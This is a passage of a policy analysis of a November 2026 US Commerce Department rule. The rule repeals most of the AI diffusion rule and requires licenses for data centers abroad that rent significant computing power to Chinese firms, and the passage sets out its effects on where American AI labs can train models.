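Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's draft defense bill in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). This gave the home share its best chance of becoming law, if senators kept the exemption as written in April. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the defense bill passed by the full House with the version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text.

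## The November 2026 rule and what now limits training abroad

Since November 19, 2026, no export rule has required American companies to keep a set share of their AI computing power in the United States. That requirement ended when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removed most of the diffusion rule. The new rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. BIS now bases license requirements on where chips go and who uses them.

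According to its own announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS did not write the rule; the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the work. (Under a recent executive order, the government uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who said they had never before seen BIS issue a rule it had not written.

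The rule took effect on the day of publication, and the public could comment only afterward. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited its authority under the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice. Chip companies had complained about the same procedure when BIS issued the diffusion rule.

### What the rule removed and what it kept

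Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, went through the deletions for investors section by section. They include:

- the approval scheme for data centers, and with it the 50%, 25% and 7% shares, the quotas for companies approved in one country and the ban on training the most advanced closed models outside the allied list;
- the worldwide license requirement and the country quotas;
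- the allied list, and the license exceptions for allies and small orders;
- ECCN 4E091, the control on the weights of advanced closed models, and BIS's claim over such weights when foreign data centers produced them with controlled chips.

BIS seems to have undone more than its January 2025 changes. It had opened the approval scheme to foreign data centers in October 2024, before there were any location shares, and Gayed describes the whole scheme as gone. If so, an American cloud company with several sites in Saudi Arabia can no longer seek one approval for the country and has to rely on ordinary licenses.

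Two parts of the diffusion rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster, including the license exception for manufacturing. This exception lets companies move chips between countries for development, production and storage. It matters more now that BIS requires licenses for Malaysia, where companies package many chips.

The other is BIS's claim to authority over foreign-made chips anywhere in the world. Before 2025 that claim depended partly on where the chips were going. The diffusion rule extended it to every destination, and BIS has kept the extension. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Japan therefore remains under American rules after it arrives, even though the shipment needs no license. If its owner later wants to rent it to Alibaba, BIS can require a license.

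### Destinations that need a license

BIS restored the list of destinations from October 2023. Exporting advanced chips to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and China, again requires a license. In practice little changed for these countries, because BIS had kept enforcing the older requirement. For countries such as Norway and Poland, the rule formalized what had been the practice since May 2025, and chips again need no license unless the buyer or the use triggers a requirement.

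BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Smuggling through Southeast Asia was already a concern, and Singapore had a prominent case that autumn. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and says some of the chips may have gone to China.

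The five new requirements do not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The company that ships the chips must report to BIS. Stan says the reports are monthly, and Gayed dates the first reporting cycle to December 1, 2026.

This treats American companies differently from those of close allies. Under the diffusion rule, a French or Japanese cloud company could have applied for the same universal status as an American one. It now needs a license for chips in Malaysia that an American competitor can install there without one. Neither needed a license there before 2025, so the French or Japanese company is worse off than it was under the 2023 rules.

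American companies have no such exclusion in the Gulf. Amazon can fill a data center in Johor, Malaysia, with chips and report the shipments, but it needs a license to send the same chips to Abu Dhabi. The risk of diversion alone doesn't explain the difference, since the trade records that suggest smuggling are for Malaysia. BIS may have left the older Gulf requirement as it was. The requirement also gives Washington leverage, as it did in the 2025 deals.

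For some large projects, whether the exclusion applies will depend on who counts as the recipient. If an American cloud company owns the chips and rents space for them from a Malaysian operator, the exclusion should apply. It is less clear whether it applies if the operator owns the chips and rents all of them to an American AI company. Morrison Foerster describes the exclusion as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". The AI company might qualify as the end user, but BIS could also decide that the operator is the end user because it uses the chips to run its rental business.

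The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing in the export control system. An American company that builds in a sixth country probably risks little, provided any new requirement comes with the same exclusion. A local company risks more, because halfway through construction it could need a license for the remaining chips.

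### Front companies and chip factories

Requiring a license for Singapore also closes part of the gap in the rules for chip factories. If a front company there orders advanced chips, the factory presumes the chips are controlled, so they now need a license.

BIS also gave factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is in a country for which a license is required. Front companies could still set up in places such as Poland. The chip would then be identified correctly under the presumption, but shipping it to Poland would need no license unless the factory knew that a Chinese company was behind the order.

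### Why renting a chip was not an export

A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia never takes possession of it. Its engineers send data and programs over the internet and receive the results. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing power in this way was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed that view in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and adds that BIS took a similar view of software. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server did not count as an export as long as the user could not download the program and received no code or controlled technology.

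This made sense for a law about moving things across borders, and it did little harm while rented computers were not very powerful. By 2023 it meant that a company could rent access to chips it could not buy. Congress tried to close the gap by giving BIS new powers. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The House passed a revised version on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services. Carnegie reported resistance from industry groups and from foreign governments that did not want Washington to have such broad power over an international service.

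The November rule takes a narrower approach that does not depend on the bill. It requires a license for the chips if the shipper knows they will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to a company from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. BIS still does not treat renting out the computing power as an export.

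The rule covers chips already in place because the definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's use within a foreign country. If a data center in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s for local customers and a year later wants to rent 2,000 of them to Tencent, the chips stay where they are but their use changes, so BIS requires the owner or operator to get a license.

The rule covers data centers anywhere abroad, and whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A data center in France or Japan that rents to a Chinese company faces the same requirement as one in Malaysia. Johnson's account incorrectly limits the rule to data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

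The new control does not seem to cover data centers in the United States. A chip that an American factory sells to a data center in Virginia has not left the country, and a change of use there is not a transfer within a foreign country. On this reading, a Chinese company could still rent 10,000 H100s there without anyone needing a license under the control, though other restrictions on particular users and uses would apply. Officials may worry less about chips on American soil because they can inspect a provider there or order it to stop. The House bill could cover such rentals directly.

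### The threshold of 12 million TPP

BIS set the threshold for a "significant" amount of computing power at 12 million TPP, which equals

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

That is about 200 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or three of the racks Nvidia sells them in. It is less than half of what the diffusion rule would have let an ordinary buyer in Brazil import each year without a license.

The number is very low for a rule about training advanced models. At the 40% utilization assumed earlier, 760 H100s would take about 10.5 years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold of the old control on weights. But a company could use them to adapt an existing model, run one for many users or train a smaller one. BIS wrote that it wanted to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models for military and intelligence work, and the low number fits that aim better than it fits the aim of limiting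 frontier training alone.

A low threshold also makes it harder to divide a large order into small ones. BIS adds up the computing power that a customer can use across "linked" data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. A customer that could combine twenty unlinked sites, each with just under 760 H100s, would have about 15,000 H100s and, at the same utilization, would reach 10^26 operations in a little over six months. Training across the sites would require connecting them, which might make them linked. But if the sites belonged to twenty different operators, each operator might see only the small order placed with it.

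It is also unclear whether computing power provided to different customers is added together. BIS describes the control as covering access for "an entity" from one of the listed places, which suggests that each customer is counted separately. Morrison Foerster writes of computing power for "companies", which could mean that ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The firm expects both the threshold and the counting method to be important subjects for public comment.

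BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user, because it did not consider them a comparable threat. This matters most for TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, whose main product is a recommender system. At the density of an older H100 site, 760 H100s need a little over one megawatt, compared with the 628 megawatts that ByteDance was expected to lease in Malaysia.

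The exemption will be hard to enforce because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. A data center operator can see how hard its chips are working and how they exchange data, which sometimes lets it guess the type of work, but otherwise it has to trust the customer. If it misjudges work that requires a license, the operator is still the one that needed the license.

Officials review license applications under the new control case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial for shipping the most powerful chips to China itself, so officials could let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia that they would not let it buy. They would at least know about the rental, and they could limit how the customer uses the chips.

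### Other tenants in the same building

The new control can also affect American companies that have no Chinese customers. BIS requires a license for chips going into a data center that serves the listed companies above the threshold. Read literally, this includes chips for the other tenants. Suppose OpenAI rents half of a building in Johor and ByteDance rents 2,000 H100s in the other half to develop chatbots. If the building's owner is American, it would not need a license just because the chips for OpenAI's half are going to Malaysia, but it might need one because ByteDance uses the same data center.

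Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves such customers from the rest. This is probably manageable for large operators. It also gives an American AI company a reason to ask who else uses a foreign site, or to take the whole building.

Data centers that already provided this much computing power to the listed companies before November 19 have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one, BIS says they will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters more to an operator that wants to expand or replace old chips than to one that already has all the chips it needs for several years.

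### What an American laboratory needs today

The table covers an American company that wants to train a frontier model. Whoever supplies or moves the chips must get any required license, so a company that rents them usually does not apply for one itself.

| Place | If an American company owns the chips | If a local company owns the chips | Limits on the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No export license | No export license | None under the export rules |
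| Norway or Japan | No license | No license | None |
| United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia | License | License | Any conditions in the license |
| Malaysia | No license, but regular reports to BIS | License, unless BIS treats the American tenant as the end user | None without a license; otherwise any conditions in it |
| China | License, which officials would presumably deny for the leading chips | The same | Any conditions in the license |

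In the foreign countries, a supplier may also need a license if the data center serves Chinese companies above the threshold. The entries for training do not cover restrictions on particular users or on uses such as weapons development.

Since January 2026, American officials have decided case by case whether to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists testing by an independent American laboratory among the conditions. An American developer could in theory apply to install H200s in Shanghai, but it would have little reason to, since it can use better chips without a license in most other countries.

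Nothing in the table depends on the size of the company's fleet. Under the diffusion rule, a company with a million H100-equivalents and universal status could have placed up to 70,000 of them in Malaysia, and would have needed BIS's permission to train a covered model there. Today it can place all of them there, train on them and keep none in the United States, provided it has a working power supply and its shipper files the required reports.

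The change is largest for companies with smaller fleets. Oracle, for example, no longer has to build elsewhere to make room for its planned investment in Malaysia. Stargate UAE still depends on licenses, and officials can approve all, part or none of it, regardless of how much computing power its owner has at home.

The present rules address the diversion of chips to China fairly directly, but hardly address the fear that the American AI industry would move abroad. An American company can satisfy every requirement in Malaysia by showing that it is American and that its chips are where it says they are. If frontier training stays mostly in the United States, it will be because companies prefer to build there, or because Congress passes one of the bills that would require trusted companies to keep half of their computing power in the country.

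### What control over models remains

With ECCN 4E091 gone, BIS has no general threshold above which the weights of a closed model need a license. An American company can train a model with 10^27 operations in Virginia and copy the weights to its own data center in Brazil. The security rules for storing weights no longer apply either, at least as conditions of the old approval. Companies still have good commercial reasons to guard a model that was expensive to train, but those reasons do not include the harm a thief could do to others with it.

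Some export controls still apply to closed weights. Unpublished technology without its own classification code usually falls into a residual category. Companies can send technology in this category to most countries without a license, but not to embargoed countries or blacklisted users. Other rules restrict exports and services that support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The repeal of the diffusion rule did not remove BIS's May 2025 policy statement on training models for such purposes, which was separate from the rule. BIS can also make limits on training a condition of any license, which matters mainly in the Gulf.

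The repeal may have weakened BIS's control over models that companies train abroad. BIS no longer claims authority over weights because they were produced on controlled chips, so a model that an American company trained in Norway and never brought home might count as foreign technology. Most companies probably wouldn't be in this position, since American engineers would handle the weights or the code from offices in California. Still, the possibility contradicts the usual assumption that training abroad gives Washington more to worry about and therefore more control.

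The strongest use of export law against a model came on June 12, 2026, when the old control was still in the regulations but BIS was not enforcing it. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, and the legal force behind the withdrawal came from export law instead. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argued that October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), that the result was a licensing system in practice.

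Export law is an awkward basis for such a step. A license requirement most naturally applies to sending weights abroad or giving them to a foreigner. Customers of a model like Anthropic's normally send it questions and receive answers without getting a copy. That is close to the hosted software that, as Wiley Rein explains, BIS had long treated as involving no export. If access through an interface is not an export, it is hard to see why export controls would require a company to withdraw a model. If it is an export, much less of the old position on remote access still applies than the November rule implies.

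Repealing ECCN 4E091 does not rule out another such order. BIS can impose a license requirement on one company by letter, without a general rule, as it did with Nvidia's chips. A developer planning a large model faces fewer written rules than it did under the diffusion rule, but it cannot be sure it will be allowed to offer the model. Moving the training to another country would not obviously help, because the company and most of its staff would still be under American jurisdiction.

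### Reactions and the comment period

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule the day BIS released it. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His statement is truer of sales than of rentals, which officials can still approve case by case.

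Gayed saw the rule mainly as deregulation, and as an advantage for American cloud companies over foreign competitors in five fast-growing markets. He recommended Nvidia shares in the same article. His point about competitors is sound, but the rule is deregulatory only compared with the diffusion rule as written. BIS had not enforced that rule's limits, so a Malaysian or Brazilian company that could buy chips freely in October 2026 now needs a license.

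The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of existing data centers that Chinese companies had used remotely. Operators had relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed those customers. If BIS now holds that some of those arrangements were already illegal, an operator that applies for a license by February could draw attention to its own past conduct.

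Comments are due by January 19, 2027. BIS will then have just over four weeks to change the threshold, or explain how to count customers and linked sites, before existing data centers need licenses on February 17.
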